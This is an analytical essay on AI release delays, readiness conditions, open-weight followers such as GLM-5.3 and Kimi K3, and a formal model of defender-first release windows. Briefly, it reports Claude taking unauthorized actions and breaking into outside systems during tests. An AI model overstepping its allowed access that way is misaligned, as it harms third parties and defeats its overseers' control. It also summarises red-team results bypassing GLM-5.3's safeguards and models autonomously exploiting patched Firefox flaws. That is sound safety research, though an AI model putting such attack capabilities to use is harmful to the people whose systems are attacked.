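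Reporters couldn't agree on whether this was a delay at all. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a postponement. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Because OpenAI gave no date and no score that would change its mind, the two descriptions have the same practical meaning. Customers did not wait long for a replacement, though. By November 17, Epoch AI was comparing the public GPT-6.2 Astra with its main competitor in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

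Comparing a model with its predecessor is a better test than an unexplained "bar" because it gives the developer a definite score to beat. But if each model only has to match the one before it, a single bad release lowers the requirement for all later models.

In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This pause is separate from the six-week delay described earlier, which applied to the training of the next model. The pause has no end date, and Amodei did not specify how accurate the filters would have to become.

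Anthropic set clearer conditions for its own staff when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Each team had to meet "exit criteria" before it could return to its usual job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So a company can write down in advance what would end a delay, at least for work it controls.

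A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a stronger system, which it called Model 2, and no plans to release it. Axios reported that employees were already using it heavily for coding and generating data. An analyst quoted in the article thought this internal use could help Anthropic stay ahead of companies that were slowing down.

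### Thirty days on paper

Governments have been less predictable than the companies. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out a license requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models mentioned earlier, one of which had been public for only three days.

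The department let them return on July 1, after 19 days. During the first week, nobody outside knew when they would return. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, put the chance that it would happen by July 1 at slightly under one half. He also argued that a filter can't separate attack from defense finely enough to stop every workaround unless Anthropic removed much of the model's coding ability. If officials had insisted on a perfect filter, no useful model could have met the condition. They evidently accepted an imperfect one or found another reason to relent.

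The government then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is in practice a licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

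This episode is better evidence that officials can use their power unpredictably than that they will delay releases indefinitely. Critics of readiness conditions can cite it with some justification, because a 30-day limit is of little use to a developer if officials can invoke another law with no limit. But the framework covers only closed models, and the June withdrawal ended sooner than a full 30-day review would have.

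Earlier that June, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for the government to have part of this power. He proposed mandatory tests of new models by outside testers, with the government able to block any model the tests showed to pose "unacceptable risks", as the Miami Herald reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The Commerce Department acted without a public test of that kind.

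### Looser rules and longer delays

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes tightened and sometimes loosened their written safety policies, and the most important changes made release easier. If incumbents wanted to make release ever harder, those policies should have become stricter over time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one requires. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not add much to the overall danger.

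The same revision also made some parts stricter. OpenAI promised a written report on whether a model's safeguards were adequate, as well as the one on its capabilities. It began to study further dangers, such as models that hide what they can do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections that increasingly capable models need, has changed in a similar way. In May 2025, about a week before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would soon apply to the model so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might try to steal the weights. This change made the launch easier.

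A larger revision followed in February 2026. It essentially allows Anthropic to release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). A spokeswoman said government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. The company also published a safety roadmap. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the new version has no mechanism to stop an unsafe release, and worried that Anthropic was losing the practical ability to pause.

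Anthropic still paused several times in the months after it loosened its written rules. It restricted Mythos Preview in April, kept Model 2 inside the company in August and held back new models in November. This was more cautious than the rules required, so they were a bad guide to what the company would do. The delays depended on the company's discretion, which it can also use to prolong the next one, so the looser written conditions offer limited reassurance to someone who fears a permanent veto.

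Both companies' rules now also depend on what competitors do. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the others may lower their own. Such a condition is unlikely to block release forever in a competitive market, but it can let the least careful developer set the standard.

### What a developer gains by waiting

Commey explains why a developer's preference is a poor guide to what is best for society. Hosted access brings the developer subscriptions, information about users and influence over the businesses that build on the model, whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer. The developer can therefore prefer more restriction than society needs, particularly if it doesn't bear the losses of defenders who had to do without the weights.

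Companies can also publish too much. A company may publish a model's weights to establish the model as a standard, sell more of another product or make a competitor's product worthless, while other people suffer the attacks that the weights make possible. If the law rarely makes the company pay for those attacks, the company has little reason to consider them when deciding whether to publish.

In Commey's notation, a developer maximizes its profit minus the share of the total harm it bears. In the invented figures below, each company bears 10% of the harm, including harm from attacks that defenders could have prevented with the weights.

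| Company and choice | Profit | Total harm | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of hosted access keeps the weights | 10 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Seller of hosted access publishes them | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Chip seller keeps the weights | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Chip seller publishes them | 5 | 24 | 2.6 |

The seller of hosted access withholds its weights even though publishing them would reduce the harm, while the chip seller publishes its weights even though doing so makes the harm six times as large. Stricter liability would correct only the chip seller's decision, because the chip seller would withhold its weights if it had to pay for more than 15% of the harm. The hosted-access seller would earn more by withholding its weights even if it had to pay for all of the harm. In practice it would pay for very little, since a hospital can hardly sue over an attack that it might have stopped with a model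 that was never published.

If this argument is right, companies that sell hosted access will be slow to publish weights. It doesn't explain why they would delay their hosted models, since they lose sales by doing so. OpenAI had meant to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Amodei called Anthropic's delays "costly", though the company has an interest in describing them that way.

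Caution can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that competitors then copied those practices to attract staff. A company may also lose less business from a delay if every company delays at once, because customers then have no better alternative.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that protection against the risks can keep up. He had also asked the government for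 a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety.

The suit concerns the pace of AI development, not the publication of weights, and its allegations are not evidence that the companies made a deal. But it does affect how companies might set readiness conditions, because customers may accuse them of restricting supply together if they agree on shared criteria for release. If each company writes its own criteria instead, it remains the judge of whether it has met them. A government or an independent standards body could write common criteria with less legal risk, though the June episode shows that government involvement doesn't guarantee clear criteria.

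### Changed conditions and bad faith

A developer can have good reasons to change a condition. For example, OpenAI closed a real gap in earlier evaluations when it tested gpt-oss by retraining it to do harm. Showing bad faith would require evidence that the developer believed it had met the condition, or that the danger was small, and changed the condition anyway for some other reason. Internal messages could provide that evidence, but public announcements rarely can.

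A policy change deserves more suspicion if the developer makes it after seeing the test results, cites no new evidence and profits from it. Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 has two of these features, since it came just before the standard would apply and made a valuable launch easier. But the old standard may also have demanded more protection than any company could provide. Meta's change of mind about openness probably suits its business if it wants to sell access to its best models, but Meta also had a test result that gave serious reason for concern about biological weapons.

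None of the five open-weight cases shows a developer meeting a published criterion and then replacing it with a harder one. This supports the developers less than it may seem to, because they published hardly any criteria precise enough for outsiders to notice a replacement. Altman's July 2025 delay, for example, had no end date, so it could have lasted two years without breaking any promise.

The cases are also few and hand-picked. Commey warns that the five releases in that paper, three of which appear here, illustrate different kinds of timing but can't show how common each kind is. People hear most about models that a company announced and later published. If a company quietly decides never to open a model, there is no postponement to count, so a list of well-known delays probably makes delays look more temporary than they are. Commey suggests recording when each model was announced,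 when hosted access began, when the weights appeared and when particular groups could use them in practice. To address the dispute about whether developers change their release conditions, the record would also need the original condition and every later version of it.

Developers delayed the open weights of GPT-2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 for safety reasons and then published them within nine months, so such delays don't always become indefinite. OpenAI published GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and gpt-oss after testing the model itself. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 on a date it had chosen in advance. Neither developer waited for hospitals, utilities or software makers to reach a stated level of protection, so these cases can't show how long a readiness condition would delay a release.

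## What foreign open releases do to a readiness condition

A readiness condition binds only the developers that adopt it or whose government imposes it, so a developer that waited for hospitals and utilities would do so while its competitors published. In June 2026, four days after the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. The National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR) sees a tension in American strategy between spreading open technology to gain influence abroad and restricting the most advanced American models.

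Some critics conclude that foreign releases defeat the purpose of the condition, because attackers can download the foreign model and only people who would have used the domestic one honestly go without. A milder view, from an article in Just Security, is that controls may gain time but can't decide who leads once innovation spreads through open weights. How much time they gain depends on how far behind the other developers are, whether they publish their models, and whether those models are good substitutes.

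### How far behind the followers are

A fast follower is a developer, often in another country, that matches a leading model within months and may publish the weights. To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, AISI matches each open model with an older closed model that scores about as well on the same tests, then counts the months between their releases. Its July 2026 estimate was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

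The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen of them suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight require at least ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI has fewer of these simulations than short tasks, so it treats the result as weaker evidence. The simulated network also has no defenders, so a model that does well there might fail against a company with an alert security team.

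Other evaluators get similar answers with different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) gives CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI. Lyptus Research, in a study covered by The Decoder, estimated how long a human would take to do the tasks each model can complete.

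| Evaluator | Open model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, reported by EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
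| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |

Lyptus also found that the length of tasks leading models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. A 5.7-month lag therefore means that open models can handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed models can handle.

The lag also doesn't account for price. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of these models, about 70 times for the price of one run with a closed model. Repeated runs help if the model fails partly by chance, but not if it lacks a skill the attack requires.

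### Kimi K3

A model can be close to the frontier in general and still be far behind at hacking. Independent evaluators ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third among all model families on several broad benchmarks, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy. But when CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested its hacking skills, it performed well below the leading closed models.

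One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, making the browser run the attacker's code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI and AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it a way in.

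Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own equipment. AKE Group gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a heavily compressed format, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires 18 specialized chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights require 70 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

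The hardware is a weaker barrier than these numbers suggest, because attackers can rent it. Companies other than the developer also host open models and sell access to them, and AISI used such companies for its own tests. A hosting company can watch for abuse and close accounts, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

### What a twelve-month delay buys

Suppose a developer finishes a model today and withholds the weights for twelve months, while a follower five months behind publishes everything it makes. In month 5, attackers can download an equivalent model. The delay keeps the capability from them for at most five months, and for the other seven the developer is withholding a model whose equivalent is already public. The protection could be shorter if someone steals the weights or gets around the safeguards on the hosted version.

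A delay of length *D* protects for at most the smaller of *D* and *L* + *H*, where *L* is the follower's lag and *H* is the time the follower holds back its weights. Extending *D* from twelve months to three years adds no protection here, because the follower still publishes in month 5.

The follower doesn't have to behave this way, though. The table changes one assumption at a time, with invented figures.

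| Change to the example | Substitute available | Protection | Rest of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 5 | 5 months | 7 months |
| The follower can find flaws by month 5 but can't build complete attacks until month 9 | Month 9 for complete attacks | 9 months against those attacks | 3 months |
| The follower holds its weights for three months | Month 8 | 8 months | 4 months |
| The follower can start catching up only when the leader opens hosted access in month 2 | Month 7 | 7 months | 5 months |
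| The first follower agrees to wait, but a second is eight months behind | Month 8 | 8 months | 4 months |

Kimi K3 resembles the second row, because it could attack a simple network but couldn't complete the hardest step of an attack on a browser. Z.AI held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks. In the example, a delay of that length would extend the protection from five months to about five and a half. Some attackers will switch to a foreign model more easily than others, so the protection will end sooner against some than against others.

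The fourth row depends on how followers catch up. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They didn't prove it, and Z.AI did not respond to Axios. According to CEPA, a policy research organization, the technology companies that signed the July letter rejected a similar charge against Kimi. They said every major lab uses distillation and policymakers shouldn't confuse it with theft.

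If followers do rely on distillation, hosted access helps them even while the weights stay private. A developer that offers a hosted version so that defenders can prepare may therefore also shorten the time defenders have. The developer could limit access to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then fewer organizations could prepare.

Followers also need chips. CEPA notes that Huawei, China's main supplier, can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. A government that wants a longer delay might therefore gain more by restricting a follower's access to computing power than by restricting its own developers' release of weights.

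A short delay can still be useful. If the leader withholds every new model, attackers who rely on open models will always be about five months behind, and defenders with early access can use that time. AISI describes the lag as a preparation window for this reason. But if the readiness condition doesn't account for foreign releases, a society that hasn't repaired its systems will still fail it after the window has closed, and the hold will continue.

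### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 2026, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills that Anthropic kept from general access. Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment because it changes one important thing without anyone planning it as a test.

The two models are close on some measures. In Anthropic's tests, reported by EconoTimes, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution in 4% of trials, against 6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in portraying an unprotected open model as dangerous. But other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed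 three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, although the leading closed models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The models differ much more in their safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

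#### Lambert's claim

By early October, GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued then that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, there would have been more attacks, but the result would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. Lambert also thought that warnings of crippling harm from open models were predictions that events could prove wrong.

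Later that month, a rush of serious flaws emerged in widely used software, including the web language PHP. Some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. The important distinction for Lambert is between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

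The August release is an imperfect guide to what a leak in April would have done, because defenders used the time in between. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview in those months to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Not all of those flaws had been repaired by August, but attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 faced defenders who had been at work for almost five months. If the autumn went better than people feared, that head start may be one of the reasons. Lambert's evidence therefore better supports the claim that society can survive an open model after a short delay than the claim that no delay was needed.

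#### Epoch AI's test

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, by Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), came out the same day as Lambert's second article and described what GLM-5.3 could do to real software. It examined the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing the code for a repair and users receiving it. During this gap, anyone can read the repair and work out which flaw it fixes.

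They gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six versions of the Firefox browser came out, between September 17 and October 26. The model had up to 48 hours per version. For all six, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

That price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed, though they think a better prompt or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in the October 27 version. A criminal would also still have to lure people to the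 page, as Lambert points out.

No hosting company's safeguards interrupted the work. Ament and colleagues had described it as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like an attacker's.

The test shows that published patches can temporarily help attackers. A readiness rule that counts them would therefore register progress just when the danger to users who haven't updated is highest. It should count installed patches instead. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping patches private until they are ready to ship and distributing them faster. They make no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

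#### The attacks that autumn

Lambert acknowledges that reported hacks increased in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained, which he takes as a sign that the system is working. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. Lambert gives that case little weight because the industry has a long history of hacks.

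According to Lambert, the disruption had so far affected only companies that run large digital products. That fits the prediction of an acceleration, but it is one commentator's impression. A count of attacks before and after the release would be much better evidence.

It is much harder to say how much of the rise GLM-5.3 caused. The timing fits, since the increase came within about two months of the release. But Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier, and the large number of newly published flaws gave attackers more to exploit, whichever model they used.

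Investigators also rarely learn which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on a private machine. The lack of major attacks publicly traced to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that no major attack used it. Attacks that defenders prevented with the model are just as hard to count. A proper comparison would require observing the same autumn without the release, which is impossible.

A better test would compare similar organizations with different levels of exposure. For instance, if GLM-5.3 is good at attacking Firefox but not Chrome, a rise in attacks on Firefox users alone would suggest that the model was responsible. Even that would reveal little about biological weapons, where no comparable open release has tested society's defenses.

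### Followers can change their minds

The arithmetic above treats the follower's decision to publish as fixed, but governments can change it. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), which cites Reuters. By August, the Jamestown Foundation saw Beijing moving toward a tiered system in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

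China also has good reasons to keep publishing open models. The Jamestown Foundation explains that developers around the world improve these models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips. Open models can also help Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's.

An article in Tech Policy Press notes that the Chinese government can stop a release, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It also argues that fear of dissidents is unlikely to lead to a crackdown, because identity checks and surveillance already limit what people can do online in China. A threat to infrastructure or national security seems a more likely reason for one.

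#### The October draft

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a wider revision that also covers biotechnology and solar power. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that one aim is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. According to EconoTimes, the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The draft doesn't name GLM-5.3.

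The draft treats different kinds of access differently:

| Way of reaching users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Not an export |
| Sending a model with restricted technology abroad for someone to run there | Covered |
| Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Open-source exports that need a license | Simplified licensing |
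| First publication of new weights that contain restricted technology | Unclear |

The last row is the one that matters for open releases, because anyone abroad can download published weights and run them locally. That looks like the kind of transfer the draft covers. The promise of simpler licenses for open-source exports also suggests that some of those exports would need a license. But technology already in the public domain is exempt, so a developer might argue that publishing the weights removes the need for permission. If that argument held, the rule would hardly restrict publication.

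It is also unclear how the rules would apply to a general model. GLM-5.3 finds flaws because it is good at programming, and the same will be true of most strong models. A restriction on any model with this skill could cover nearly every frontier release, while one limited to specialized tools would miss the models that worry other governments most.

Comments closed on November 15, but both questions remained open because the ministries still had to issue the final catalogue. Exporters already had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* asks whether China's support for open models is ending and describes the draft as a potential shift. But the draft might change little, since the ministry says most AI technology would remain free to export and calls the review routine.

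If China restricts the release of weights but not hosted access, its developers would have the same incentive as American incumbents to sell access and keep their best models private. An American delay would then provide protection for longer. People who now run Chinese models on their own computers would lose their main supply of capable open models.

### Release at home or shared conditions

Some people argue that foreign releases are a reason to publish more at home. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave the world's open ecosystem to China. The argument is that people who want open models will use whatever is available, so delaying American releases will lead them to use foreign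 models instead.

An article in Lawfare compares the spread of foreign open-weight models to the spread of Chinese telephone equipment in poorer countries. Ethiopia relied on one Chinese supplier and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. Open weights cost almost nothing to obtain, but a country that builds its services around them also comes to need the surrounding technology. The dependence is less direct than with a telephone network because anyone can keep a copy of a published model, but users may still rely on the original developer for the next version.

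This is a good reason for a home developer to publish a model about as capable as the best foreign one, but a weaker reason to publish the frontier model. In the example with a five-month lag, releasing the leader's newest model right away would let attackers download a capability five months earlier than they otherwise could. Releasing it in month 5 would add much less risk and still give users a choice, but some users will already have built on the foreign model and won't want to switch.

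Attackers can also keep using GLM-5.3 after a safer American model is released, or retrain the American model if it suits them better. A domestic release therefore mostly addresses dependence on foreign models and doesn't reduce misuse.

Others would rather apply the same readiness condition to the developers that are close behind. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A shared condition would apply before publication, in every country with a developer close enough behind for its releases to matter.

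There is some basis for such an agreement. In September 2026 the US and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Both governments have now used or proposed export controls on AI models, partly because they fear AI-assisted hacking. But exchanging information about an incident is much easier than agreeing on when a company may publish. China's draft would let its companies keep selling hosted access to the same capabilities abroad, so its aim is partly to keep valuable technology at home.

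An agreement would last only as long as its members stay ahead of everyone else. If the follower five months behind joins and the next is eight months behind, the agreement adds three months. To gain years, it would need many more members or limits on the chips that outsiders can buy. The effort is easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking tools that several companies can already build, because a defense against biological weapons could take years and every government has reason to fear an outbreak.

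A shared condition would also increase the risk of an indefinite veto. OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their open releases partly by pointing to comparable models that were already public. If every capable developer accepts the same condition, nobody publishes the first such model, and no one can use that justification to end the wait. Critics would then have a much stronger reason to insist on an end date, and the governments that set the condition would have to agree on what happens on that date.

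## A model of whom a delay holds back

An agreement on release would slow both attackers and defenders who rely on published weights. In July 2026 Commey published a mathematical model of this problem, and revised it in October. It concerns who would be first to get the capability another way if a laboratory withheld its AI model.

### The actors and their options

In Commey's setup, a laboratory has finished an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders. If it withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries such as a state agency or a criminal organization will look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill the hosted version, buy access through an intermediary, build their own model or download a foreign one. Defenders such as small utilities and open-source maintainers will also look for a substitute, but they usually have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic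 attackers misuse whatever is easy to get rather than searching, so they matter mainly once anyone can download the weights.

Each of the two searching groups finds an adequate substitute for a given task at some average rate per year. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years respectively. The rates of separate routes add up, so if adversaries had a rate of 0.25 for theft and 0.70 for foreign releases, for example, their total would be 0.95. Groups search harder when they value the capability more or can search more cheaply, so a rich criminal group may well be faster than a hospital.

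Commey compares four policies by social welfare, which is the benefit to everyone minus harm. Harm grows faster than the gap between what attackers and defenders can do. Welfare also accounts for casual misuse, benefits such as privacy and competition, and a one-time loss from publishing weights, which nobody can then recall. Later years count for less, at a discount rate of 35% a year.

| Policy | Who gets the AI model | Welfare at baseline |
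|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders now, everyone after 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone now, with default safeguards | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | Approved users only, permanently | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone now, with few safeguards | −1.955 |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between policies are meaningful. At the baseline, the best window is only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, while permanent control is clearly worse than either.

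### Who gains time from a restriction

If the laboratory keeps its weights private forever, a group that finds substitutes at rate *r* can expect to have the capability for *r* / (ρ(*r* + ρ)) discounted years, where ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline, this is 2.09 discounted years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, a difference of about two months.

The expression always rises with *r*. Restriction therefore gives more access time to whichever group finds substitutes faster, adversaries or defenders. Its supporters intend the advantage to go to defenders.

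Whether to publish depends on more than access time, because publication also helps people who would otherwise have had no substitute. Over *T* years, release adds an expected *q* × e^(−*rT*) to a group's capability, where *q* is how useful the AI model is to the group and e^(−*rT*) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. Over one year at the baseline, release adds 0.47 to defenders and 0.43 to adversaries. Adversaries gain less because, although they can do slightly more with the AI model, they are more likely to have found a substitute already.

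Release can also easily add more capability to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months, so release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders over the first year. In another, adversaries find a substitute four times as fast as defenders, but the AI model is five times as useful for attack as for defense, so release still adds slightly more capability to adversaries (0.68) than to defenders (0.61).

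Opportunistic attackers gain the most from a release, compared with what they would otherwise have had, because they would almost never have found a substitute. They therefore get nearly the full benefit of the AI model. Critics and supporters of restrictions can both be right, since restrictions may stop many petty criminals while hardly hindering a foreign intelligence service.

### When release overtakes permanent control

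Permanent control protects people less when adversaries find substitutes faster. In a simplified version of the equations, Commey proves that this can produce a threshold rate, below which control is better and above which release is better.

The threshold is λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ). Here θ is the amount by which release would be worse than control if adversaries never found a substitute, divided by the total harm adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day.

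Suppose, with invented figures, that release would be worse by 1.5 and that the total harm would be 3. Then θ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If release would be worse by 2.4, θ rises to 0.8, and release is better only if they need less than about nine months. If it would be worse by more than 3, which can happen when casual misuse or the irreversible loss is severe, there is no threshold and control is better however fast adversaries are. There is also no threshold if the benefits of openness are so large that release is better even when adversaries never find a substitute.

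In the full equations with Commey's baseline values, the threshold between permanent control and safeguarded release is about three years. At the baseline, adversaries need only about one year, which is why control does badly there.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equally good AI model. Withholding the weights can't take that capability away, but publishing them may still cause harm. Release is better only if its yearly gains, including the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, exceed the yearly harm from casual misuse by more than ρ times the irreversible loss. With a loss of 0.38, the margin has to be more than 0.133 a year. So even when a foreign release removes the main reason for a restriction, the laboratory still needs a positive reason to publish.

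### The chance of a real head start

A defender-first window is useful only if defenders finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, the chance of this in a window of τ years is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the defenders' chance of winning the race if it has no time limit. The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. A longer window raises only the second part, so no window can give defenders a better chance than μ/(μ + λ).

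At the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average, and λ is 0.95. The table also shows a case in which adversaries need only five months, and Commey's example of slow defenders facing fast adversaries.

| Case | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Faster adversaries (μ = 2.5, λ = 2.4) | 36% | 47% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
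| Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

At the baseline, doubling the window from one year to two raises the chance by only two percentage points. About 92% of defenders have deployed protection after a year, but many of them did so after adversaries had found a substitute, and a longer window can't change that. In the last row, even an endless window gives defenders only a one-in-nine chance. In that case, extending the delay achieves almost nothing, and the laboratory would do better to help defenders work faster.

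This is the best mathematical argument against waiting as long as readiness takes, at least where adversaries have other routes. It doesn't apply if λ is close to zero, because an endless wait would then almost always succeed. That may be the case for a biological capability that only one careful developer has.

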